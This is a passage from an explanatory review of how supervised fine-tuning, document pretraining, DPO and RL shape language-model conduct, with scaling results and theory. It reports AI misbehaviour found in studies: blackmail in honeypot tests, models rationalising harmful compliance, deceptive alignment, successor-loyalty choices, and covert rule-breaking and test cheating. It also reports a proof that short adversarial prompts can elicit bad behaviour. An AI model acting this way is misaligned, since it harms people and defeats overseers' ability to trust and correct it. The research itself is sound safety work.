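| All | 52.5% | 60.3% |
| Easy | 82.0% | 96.8% |
| Medium | 67.4% | 73.3% |
| Hard | 27.7% | 37.8% |

Smaller datasets of 64,000 solutions each gave the same ranking. Training on 64,000 problems with one solution each worked best, followed by 16,000 problems with four solutions each, then 8,000 with eight. The additional problems helped at every difficulty level. The student model was already a trained programming assistant, but it had scored only 17.5% before this training, so it had plenty of room to improve.

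### Varying the tools as well as the tasks

The most extensive recent experiment is on agents that complete tasks by calling software tools. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) had a model write 64 simulated apps, such as shops and messaging services, and 458,752 tasks to do in them. They then trained 849 models by SFT on different selections of GLM-5.2's successful attempts at these tasks, and tested the models on apps that were not in the training data.

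With up to 512 tasks, concentrating them on 8 apps gave the best results. From 4,096 tasks upwards, spreading the same number of tasks over 64 apps was clearly better, and results with 8 apps levelled off much lower. The apps still had unused tools, since even 1,024 tasks used only about half the tools in a typical app. Changing the data inside an app while keeping the task the same also became more useful as the dataset grew.

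Szot and colleagues summarised the results in a formula with two factors:

$$P = \sigma\bigl(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A\,S\,K)\bigr)\;\sigma\bigl(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\bigr)^{\nu}.$$

Here $A$ is the number of apps, $T$ the number of tasks per app, $S$ the number of starting databases per task and $K$ the amount of irrelevant data in each database. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. As $T$ grows, the second factor approaches 1, so more tasks in the same apps only bring the score closer to the first factor. Raising the first factor requires more apps, more starting databases or more irrelevant data.

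They fitted the formula to the smaller training runs and used it to predict the largest ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. They also trained a 4B model on two datasets of 32,768 tasks each. The more varied dataset raised the model's success rate on an outside test, AppWorld, from 38.4% to 45.0%. For a 27B model the difference was only 0.3 points, so variety mattered less when the model was already good.

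Adding more examples can make a model worse if they lack variety or difficulty. Training on an older collection of 335,000 simulated tool-use examples left the models scoring lower than before in five of eight comparisons. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from other studies that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than the amount. The rising curves are consistent with this, since the gains came mainly from adding new kinds of problem.

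### More examples or more training

In most experiments, models trained on larger datasets also train for longer. Wu and colleagues' standard set-up makes eight passes through the data, so a model trained on 200,000 examples receives about six times as many updates as one trained on 32,000. Part of the improvement may come from the extra updates rather than the extra examples. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this part can be large, because training on the same 200,000 problems gave a score of 42.9% after three passes and 60.3% after eight. The three-pass score is about the same as the score for 32,000 problems in their scaling experiment.

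In the experiment described in the first section, Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates fixed and found that training on 400 reasoning examples 128 times worked better than training on 51,200 examples once, largely because the model learned to finish its attempts. On graduate-level science questions, Olmo3-7B finished 31% of its attempts after one pass over 51,200 examples and got 43% of the finished ones right. After 16 passes over 3,200 examples, it finished 99% and got 41% of those right. The attempts it finished after the single pass were probably the easier ones, so the similar accuracy suggests that repetition may also have improved its reasoning.

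Olmo3-7B's average accuracy was no higher after 128 passes over the training data (38.4%) than after 16 (38.5%). Gains stopped once a model could predict nearly every token in its training data. The smaller Qwen3-4B memorised its data sooner, and its accuracy peaked at 29% after eight passes, then fell to 12% after 128.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of repetition and new data more fully. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematical reasoning in three runs of 640 updates each.

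| Examples | Passes | Examples per update | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 92.9% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 94.9% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 95.1% |

Repetition raised scores on the harder tests by about 13 points between the first two rows. Between the second and third, using eight times as many examples with the same number of passes added another 3 to 4 points. New examples still helped, at a little over 1 point per doubling, although the last model also processed eight times as much text. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the similar gains on AIME and GPQA are more convincing together than either would be alone. On MATH-500, gains appear to level off over the same eightfold increase because the scores are already near 95%.

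Short training can also make a gain look like a loss. Ren and colleagues found that instruction following and the quality of open-ended answers were below the base model's level after one pass over the data but above it after eight. But in one of O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, a model fine-tuned on customer-support data scored 0.73 on instruction following after two passes and only 0.34 after eight. Long reasoning examples seem to need more passes than short, specialised ones, so no fixed number of passes gives a fair comparison between datasets. A sweep can avoid much of this problem by trying several training lengths at each dataset size and comparing the best results.

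Repeating examples may do harm that appears only after further training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions, using either 4,480 solutions once each or 579 about eight times each. Both models solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained both on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The first stayed at 94.8%, but the second fell to 86.0%. A third model, trained on the same 579 problems just as often but with a different solution each time, stayed at 95.0%, so the drop was caused by repeating the same solutions and not by the small number of problems.

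Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The loss also depended on continuing to train the same LoRA weights. When Sheikh merged these into the model and trained new ones on the same instructions, accuracy didn't fall. Still, models trained on two different datasets can seem equivalent at the end of SFT but differ after the next stage of training, which most developers of general assistants will add.

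### How far this applies to conduct

Among these tasks, instruction following is the closest to alignment, and it improved slowly. Each doubling of the Dolly data raised Llama-3-8B's score by 3%, and each doubling of the Conifer data, which is closer to what the test measures, raised it by 6%. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that these scores rose less regularly than those for mathematics. The test checks features such as word counts and required phrases, so a model could score well on it and still give harmful advice.

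Training a model to reason better can make it behave worse. Ren and colleagues found that training three base models on long mathematical reasoning made them comply with more harmful requests. Training on the same problems and final solutions, without the long reasoning, increased compliance much less. After the long-reasoning training, 67% of responses to harmful requests contained passages in which the model justified helping, for example by supposing that the request was educational. The figure was 31% with the reasoning removed and 6% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to work around obstacles and treated its own tendency to refuse as an obstacle. Improvement in mathematics is therefore not evidence that safety is improving too.

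The lack of an answer key affects the training data as well as the tests. Wu and colleagues ran several solutions to each programming problem and treated the most common output as correct. With eight solutions, that output was right 94.7% of the time on problems with known answers. A model trained on solutions checked this way scored 53.4%, compared with 47.0% for one trained on unchecked solutions. A vote among models on an ethical question would show only what the models agree on, including any mistakes they share.

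Checking isn't always so important for skills. Chan and colleagues found no significant gain from removing wrong answers from their database-query data, and Kopiczko and colleagues got equally good results from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. A failed attempt at a hard problem still contains many useful steps. Checking probably does matter for conduct, because a response in which the assistant blackmails someone demonstrates the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

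Tests that count a definite event, such as whether the model committed blackmail, come closest to having an answer key. On such tests, Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour was still falling between 29 and 85 million tokens of training data, so conduct can also keep improving beyond the first few thousand examples. The tool-use results suggest why this improvement might stop. If kinds of ethical situation work like apps, more examples of the same few situations will improve a model only up to a limit, and only new situations will raise that limit. The success of the "difficult advice" data is consistent with this, but that dataset differed from the test-like scenarios in several ways. A proper test would vary the number of situations separately from the number of examples in each, as Szot and colleagues did with apps and tasks.

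## Arguments over whether demonstrations alone can align a model

Even if a developer had good examples of conduct in as many kinds of situation as they liked, researchers would still disagree about whether SFT on those examples alone could align a model. They disagree partly about what counts as SFT, because developers use the same loss in two quite different procedures.

### What counts as SFT alone

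The simpler procedure is to train a model once on a fixed dataset. The developer can instead have the model write its own responses, train it on those that pass a check, and repeat the process with the improved model. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this loop on reasoning problems in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning for each question. They then fine-tuned the original model on the attempts that reached the known answer, and repeated this until scores stopped rising. The final model scored 72.5% on common-sense questions, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger that gave its answers directly.

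The repeated procedure is close to RL. Let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if a response passes the check and 0 if it fails. RL maximises the pass rate $J = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

A developer can estimate this by sampling responses from the current model, discarding the failures, and raising the log-probability of the rest, which is exactly an SFT update. Zelikman and colleagues' loop only approximates this procedure, because they used the model's most probable response rather than random samples and made several updates before generating new responses.

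When a model trains on a selection of its own responses, all the information comes from the selection. If every response passed, the gradient would be $\sum_y \nabla p_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$ on average, so training on unselected samples of the model's own text changes nothing on average. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They show that one variant of SPIN, a method that contrasts each demonstration with the model's own response, makes the same updates on average as ordinary SFT.

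With a fixed dataset, the responses come from a distribution $q$ that doesn't change as the model learns. Since $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for every positive $u$, setting $u = p_\theta/q$ gives

$$J = \sum_y q\,R\,\frac{p_\theta}{q} \;\ge\; \sum_y q\,R\left(1 + \log \frac{p_\theta}{q}\right).$$

Maximising the right-hand side is the same as SFT on the responses that passed. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) describes SFT on filtered data as maximising a lower bound on the RL objective. The two sides are equal when $p_\theta = q$ but can diverge as the model changes, so it matters to sample again in each round.

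"SFT alone" here means training on one fixed set of demonstrations, however the developer wrote, filtered or revised them. Success from repeatedly selecting a model's outputs and training on them is better seen as evidence for RL with a reward of 0 or 1. The filtered transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4 are a borderline case because the model wrote them itself but Anthropic collected them only once.

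### Compounding errors

During SFT, a model predicts each step of a demonstration from the teacher's earlier steps, but in use it continues from its own. An agent that runs the wrong command may get an error message that isn't in its training data. If the teacher never made mistakes, the data also contains no examples of admitting a mistake.

Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. If a model errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step on the teacher's path, it can make up to about $\varepsilon T^2$ mistakes over $T$ steps. It has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and independent errors, the numbers are:

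| Steps | Chance of no mistake | Expected mistakes if it recovers at once | Expected mistakes if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 901 |

A hundred steps is not many for an agent, so this looks like a serious objection to SFT alone. But the table assumes that the error rate stays at 1% however long the task is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the rate can fall as demonstrations get longer, because each one gives the model more steps to learn from. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

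$$\text{shortfall in reward} \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is now the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. The number of steps doesn't appear. If the reward is 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, the guarantee is the same for 10 steps as for 1,000.

The proof relies on the student and teacher following the same path until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, and training on the teacher's path can reduce it. The log loss helps because its sum over all the steps is the loss on the whole demonstration. To keep the chance of any mistake near 10%, the error rate per step must be 0.1% over 100 steps and 0.01% over 1,000. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, SFT can reach the lower rate without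 more demonstrations.

Those conditions are demanding. The student must be able to represent the teacher exactly and use the same weights at every step, as transformers do. The total reward must also have a fixed limit. If the student can lose one point at every step, the shortfall can grow in proportion to $T$, though not to $T^2$. When the teacher's choices are partly random, as a language model's usually are, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall generally shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

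In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the shortfall. In their one language task, closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. They attribute this to the teacher having to be more complex to handle longer sequences.

When a small model imitates a large one, the hardest requirement to meet is that the student can represent the teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that without it, even with unlimited data, ordinary training can find a model whose error exceeds the best available student's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. In the worst case, the factor has no limit. Changing the loss can reduce the factor to roughly the number of steps, but no lower if the loss is still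 a sum over separate steps. A different statistical method keeps the factor constant at any sequence length, but takes too much computation to be practical.

The older remedy is to collect corrections where the student goes wrong. In Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm, the student acts, the expert labels each state it reaches with the right action, and the student trains on all the data so far. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with at most $u$ in added task loss, the total task loss grows as $uT\varepsilon$ rather than $T^2\varepsilon$. DAgger uses an SFT loss, but its dataset depends on the student's behaviour, so it isn't SFT alone.

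Developers of language-model agents have taken up the idea. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes student and teacher turns in software tasks and reports better results than SFT with 4B and 8B models. In *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), the teacher takes over from a state the student has reached and finishes the task. The paper reports that tool errors fell from 7.63% to 0.99% of tool-using steps, and that repetition of failed actions fell from 74% to 8%.

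Compounding error doesn't explain every failure of agents trained this way. In some methods the teacher only scores the student's tokens and never acts. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) let the teacher act from late states where the two disagreed most, and in every environment it did better than the student had done from the same states. This is evidence against the common explanation that these methods do poorly because the student reaches states the teacher can't handle. The teacher could still recover from those states, but the student had not learned to do so from its scores.

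Compounding errors matter little for a single refusal or short advice, but they matter more for an agent working over many turns. For such agents, the best-supported conclusion is that a fixed dataset needs to include demonstrations of recovering from mistakes.

### Motives that produce the same demonstrations

Suppose one model answers honestly because it values honesty, and another because it has learned that honest answers win approval. Call their dispositions $A$ and $B$. After $n$ demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives

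$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_A(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_B(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

If both dispositions would produce the same responses, every factor in the product is 1. In the earlier toy example, each demonstration doubled the odds of the desired manner, but here even a million demonstrations would leave the odds unchanged. Which disposition the model learns then depends on its earlier training and on which one is easier to learn.

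*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run, either to maximise profit or to follow a charter of seven rules. The researchers first trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air on documents describing dispatchers with one motive or the other. Both versions then went through SFT on 8,192 examples where both motives led to the same choice. In a third condition, 164 of these (2%) were replaced with examples where the motives diverged and the response went against the earlier training. The table shows how often each model acted on its original motive in new cases where the two conflicted.

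| Motive from earlier training | After 8,192 ambiguous examples | With 164 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The ambiguous demonstrations left the two models behaving in opposite ways, as the argument predicts. But 164 informative examples changed behavior that thousands of ambiguous ones had not. A developer who can think of the rival motive can therefore often write examples that count against it. This sensitivity also makes mistakes in the data dangerous, because if 2% of the demonstrations were bad, they could undo good earlier training just as easily.

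Collecting more prompts is a poor way to find the informative cases. If two motives lead to different behavior on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no such prompt, and a sample of 50,000 would contain about five. Writing 164 on purpose takes much less effort, but the developer has to know which motives to rule out. Asking the model may not help. In Baines and colleagues' ordinary chat tests, the charter-trained model endorsed the charter about as often after the 164 examples as without them.

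Training on responses that state reasons is another way to separate motives. The SFT loss covers the explanation as well as the choice, so two motives that lead to the same action but different explanations no longer have a likelihood ratio of 1. The experiments on stated reasons also suggested that learning to write a policy can make a model follow it. But a model could still give both the expected answer and the expected explanation because its trainers want them.

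The hardest version of that problem is deceptive alignment, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines as a model working towards the training objective only as a means to some other goal. Such a model might behave differently once training no longer affects it. Developers can't demonstrate good conduct outside training, because any demonstration they train on is part of training. They can simulate a situation outside training, but a deceptively aligned model would have reason to behave differently there only if it believed the situation was real.

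Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They show that behaviour can't reveal an agent's preferences unless the observer assumes something about how rational the agent is, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. A chess player who keeps losing might want to win but play badly, or want to lose and be good at it. If two agents act alike in every possible situation, the difference in their motives doesn't affect what they do. It starts to matter if an agent changes, for instance if the chess player gets better at carrying out plans.

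The same problem arises in RL. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes an AI's goals, observes that models with very different motives could all earn high reward. A reward for the final outcome gives even less information than a demonstration, because it ignores the explanation. RL does let the model try actions that no demonstrator thought of, and the reward may penalise one that reveals a bad motive.

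### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate

SFT needs a person or model to produce the right behaviour first. People may not demonstrate everything they want, even when they know what it is. Baines and colleagues also trained models on clear demonstrations of five of the charter's seven rules. Without earlier documents about the charter, the models followed those five almost perfectly, but GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two only 19% of the time and Gemma 27B only 26%. Those two rules were arbitrary inventions, so the models could not guess them. A model is more likely to fill gaps in demonstrations of ordinary morality, because it has read about morality in pretraining.

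The problem is worse for tasks beyond human ability. If nobody can write a sound plan for running an automated power grid, the dataset can't include a human demonstration of one. Using an AI teacher doesn't solve this, because someone still has to know that its plan is sound. More data brings the student closer to its source but doesn't correct the source's consistent mistakes, as discussed in the section on generating models.

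The usual reply is that judging a response can be easier than writing one. A person who couldn't design a bridge might still notice that a calculation had left out the wind. Swamy and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this. A reward model learns from the same comparisons that a developer could use to train the assistant directly, so it can't contain more information than those comparisons. They prove that under ideal conditions, including a reward model and an assistant of equivalent capacity, training directly and training through a reward model produce equally good models. In practice, using a reward model usually works better. The best-supported explanation they examined was that on some problems, a model that judges responses well is simpler than one that writes them well, and therefore easier to learn. RL then has to search only among models that a simple judge would rate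 highly.

SFT alone can use some of this advantage because a developer can judge and revise responses before training, as in the rewriting step of Anthropic's pipeline. When their model couldn't solve a problem, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answer, had it write the reasoning that led there, and deleted the answer from the prompt before training. This gave the model good reasoning to imitate on problems it could not yet solve, but the method requires a known answer.

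Selection also becomes less reliable as good responses become rarer. Suppose a judge accepts every good draft and wrongly accepts 1% of bad ones:

| Good drafts from the teacher | Drafts needed per accepted response | Bad responses in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 5% | 17 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 91% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but on the hardest tasks, where developers need it most, its rare mistakes make up most of the dataset. Training on that data would teach the student to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts, and RL with the same judge could do the same. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives limits that hold for any training algorithm given a base model and a reward, but it too relies on an ideal reward. Lacking a demonstrator is therefore mainly a problem for SFT, while every method needs a judge.

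### Bad behaviour that keeps some probability

A model could behave well on every ordinary prompt and still have a prompt that makes it misbehave. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions such a prompt always exists. They treat a model's distribution of text as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

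$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

Alignment training makes $\alpha$ small. But a prompt changes the weights, because text that is more probable under $P_-$ raises the odds of that component. If each sentence raises the log-odds by at least $\beta$ on average, then some prompt of about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\tau} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average behaviour to within $\tau$ of the bad component's, or makes it worse still. Behaviour scores run from −1 to 1.

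This is troubling because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically as the bad component becomes rarer. Wolf and colleagues estimate that, for Llama models, $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ is between 5 and 20. With $\tau = 0.1$, the formula then gives prompts of between one and seven sentences, even though $\alpha$ is below one in ten million. At $\beta = 5$, making the bad component ten times rarer adds less than half a sentence. A developer could therefore reduce a model's ordinary misbehaviour rate severalfold and hardly improve its resistance to an adversary.

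Besides a small chance of bad behaviour, the theorem requires a bad component that stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. A model that responded more cautiously as a prompt grew stranger might have no such component. Wolf and colleagues can't extract the components of a real model, so they used a separately fine-tuned model as a stand-in for $P_-$. In their test on Llama 2 13B Chat, behaviour shifted after roughly the predicted number of sentences. This supports the account for one family of models and a few traits, such as agreeableness, but doesn't show that every aligned model must contain such a component.

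The theorem is a weak objection to SFT in particular, because it covers any training that leaves the bad component some weight. Llama 2 Chat, for instance, was trained with both SFT and RL from human feedback. Choosing the best of $N$ responses adds only $(\log N)/\beta$ sentences to the required prompt. Wolf and colleagues also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained one. They suggest that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out, though their comparison can't show whether SFT or RL was responsible.

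SFT might still leave a larger $\alpha$ than methods that penalise bad responses directly, because it makes bad responses less likely only by making the demonstrated ones more likely, on the prompts in the dataset. By the formula, though, even a thousandfold reduction in $\alpha$ would lengthen the required prompt by only about 1.4 sentences at $\beta = 5$. Against a determined adversary, a developer would probably gain more from defences outside the model, such as limiting prompt length or screening inputs and outputs.

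## What documents, preference training and reinforcement learning add

Developers of general assistants almost never stop at SFT, so its theoretical limits matter most where the other training stages can't make up for them. Experiments have tested adding some of these stages. Training on documents about how an AI behaves usually comes before SFT, and preference training and RL usually come after it.

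### Reading about AI before acting as one

A base model is pretrained on a great deal of text about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people, so it may predict that an AI assistant will behave the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the material about AI.

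The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI took the good option in one model's documents and the bad option in the other's. The documents included news articles, research papers and film plots. The researchers then tested the models on similar situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

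| Material about AI | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers wrote no documents for the questions in the last column, so memorised answers alone don't explain the drop to 6%. But guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect indecision as much as a bad disposition.

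All four models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations that included 150,000 safety examples, and the same DPO. With a system prompt instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. A very large SFT dataset therefore left much of the problem in place. But its safety examples were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. Demonstrations on the same subjects as the documents would have made a fairer comparison.

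The documents also worked when added late in training. After SFT and DPO, models given 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of base-model training had a rate within 2 points of models given about ten times as many throughout. Developers could therefore try document training on an existing base model. Document training lowered average scores on seven ability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points, and it did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

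### Documents about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues think something similar explains why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests. They suggest that the models treated the prompt of an agentic test as the start of a dramatic story, and continued it as an AI in fiction might, because their safety training had covered little besides chat.

They tried to change that expectation by training a base model on stories in which an AI behaves as Anthropic's constitution recommends, then applying SFT on ordinary chats. Just 14 million tokens of stories significantly lowered misbehaviour on the honeypots, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% comes from one scenario and a model with little other training, so it isn't comparable with the 22% average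 for the finished Claude Sonnet 4.

Stories can describe a character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. Kutasov and colleagues wrote about 12,000 stories in which the AI showed good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They don't know whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

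Kutasov and colleagues also compared documents with chats that had the same content. For each document, Claude wrote a user question that a lightly reworded version of the document would answer. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models become accustomed to learning facts from documents during pretraining, whereas the chats may teach a model that the assistant makes things up when asked about its values.

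When Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini's traits, early versions got better at listing the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Many weeks of work brought no improvement in behaviour and often a severe loss of ability. Results improved after the team planned each document around a trait, the action that would show it and the reason for that action. The team also started from a pretrained model instead of one already trained to chat. Starting from the chat model had made some tests hard to interpret, because a model that could no longer use tools could look like one that was refusing to misuse them.

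Document training improved results on most of DeepMind's four alignment tests, often adding to the gains from SFT. SFT on synthetic chats improved results on all four and was the easier and more reliable method for this model. The tests differed from the single-exchange advice in the SFT data, and included long conversations with a deluded client and agentic tasks where breaking a rule would improve performance.

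### Whether the effect survives RL

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit of documents lasts by preparing four versions of a small Claude model and training each with RL aimed at harmlessness.

| Documents about the constitution | SFT data |
|---|---|
| No | Generic chats and agentic tasks |
| Yes | The same generic data |
| Yes | High-quality responses on harmlessness |
| Yes | High-quality responses about the model's values |

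The researchers tracked the models on honeypots, questions about the constitution and a broader automated assessment. The advantage from documents and high-quality SFT data lasted through RL, and they report that the combination produced a qualitatively better final model. But no model was trained on high-quality SFT data without documents, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit that data would have produced alone.

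OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens). They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third copy got neither set. All three then had SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

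The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. On Tice and colleagues' two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the original study. On five of seven chat tests, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same. The model trained on good examples did better on blackmail, while the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On agentic tests of covert rule-breaking and cheating at impossible programming tasks, the three models' average scores were statistically indistinguishable.

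Training on documents about badly behaved AIs even seemed to help. On every chat test, both models trained on documents did at least as well as the one trained without them. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after SFT and DPO, the model with added bad examples chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. The idea that models simply adopt the behaviour described in their training data can't explain these results. Perhaps detailed accounts of misbehaviour make it easier for later training to identify and suppress.

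| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | AIs choosing a good or bad action | Claude's values, with stories that give reasons | A subset of Tice and colleagues' |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with safety data about misuse | SFT, then RL on harmlessness | SFT and RL on reasoning, with no safety data |
| Tests least like the documents | New two-choice questions | Honeypots and an automated assessment | Agentic tests of covert action and cheating |
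| Effect on those tests | Large | Large for blackmail | None detectable on average |

The two companies' results conflict less than they appear to. Both tested blackmail, and documents about good conduct helped in both cases. Their tests of persistence differed because Anthropic's RL rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. The documents also differed. Anthropic's described one character in depth, and later training on chats could bring out that character. OpenAI's described what various AIs had done in particular scenarios.

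No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so the reason for the difference remains uncertain. Most plausibly, documents influence conduct mainly when later training encourages the same character. The ship-dispatcher experiment fits this, since a few contrary demonstrations largely overrode what the documents had taught. OpenAI's result is good evidence that adding generic stories about good AIs is not enough to make an agent behave well after extensive RL on other tasks. The OpenAI researchers caution that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that other kinds of document may work better.

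### What preference pairs add

In DPO, the loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the model before DPO, $\sigma$ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss discourages moving away from $p_0$.

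Raghavendra and colleagues found that SFT was the best use of fewer than 1,000 examples, but that larger budgets should go mostly to preference pairs. They also tested DPO without any SFT. Small models improved little or not at all. Larger ones eventually improved on summarisation and instruction following, but only modestly on mathematics. The base model often answered mathematics problems with a word or phrase, whereas the preferred responses worked through the steps. Because DPO penalises large departures from the base model's behaviour, even 10,000 pairs didn't teach the expected format.

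Using a tenth of the budget for SFT fixed this. With 1,000 SFT examples and 9,000 pairs, the model learned the format and its mathematics score rose substantially. Across such tests, starting with SFT on under 10% of the budget improved results by 15 to 20%. The rapid early gains from SFT therefore give preference training a better starting point, even when later SFT examples add little.

The best split between SFT data and preference pairs also depends on price. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for GPT-4o to write an SFT response and $0.0011 for it to judge a pair, which strengthens the case for pairs. SFT was the better purchase only when the budget was small or a response cost much less than a judgement. Responses were much cheaper than judgements in the experiment that Banerjee and colleagues priced in dollars, where nearly all the money went on judging. A developer with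 that pipeline might do better to buy more SFT data or judge each pair fewer times.

Raghavendra and colleagues used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and tested skills, helpfulness and summarisation. Google DeepMind's comparison on Gemini 3 Flash is more relevant to alignment. For each prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a preferred response while its system prompt described the desired trait, and a rejected response without that description. The researchers trained Flash on these pairs instead of doing SFT on the synthetic chats.

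Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected responses extremely unlikely without making the preferred ones more likely. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms in brackets. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and of the rejected one by 25. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, although the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred response.

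A bounded version of DPO reduced this problem. It sometimes did slightly better than SFT, but it was harder to keep stable, so the researchers concluded that it wasn't worth using instead. This doesn't contradict Raghavendra and colleagues, who got their best results from preference training after SFT, because DeepMind tested preference pairs as a replacement for demonstrations of the traits. A model that had already learned from those demonstrations might still benefit from pairs, particularly if the rejected responses showed real misconduct instead of the teacher's default answers.

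### SFT and RL on the same requests

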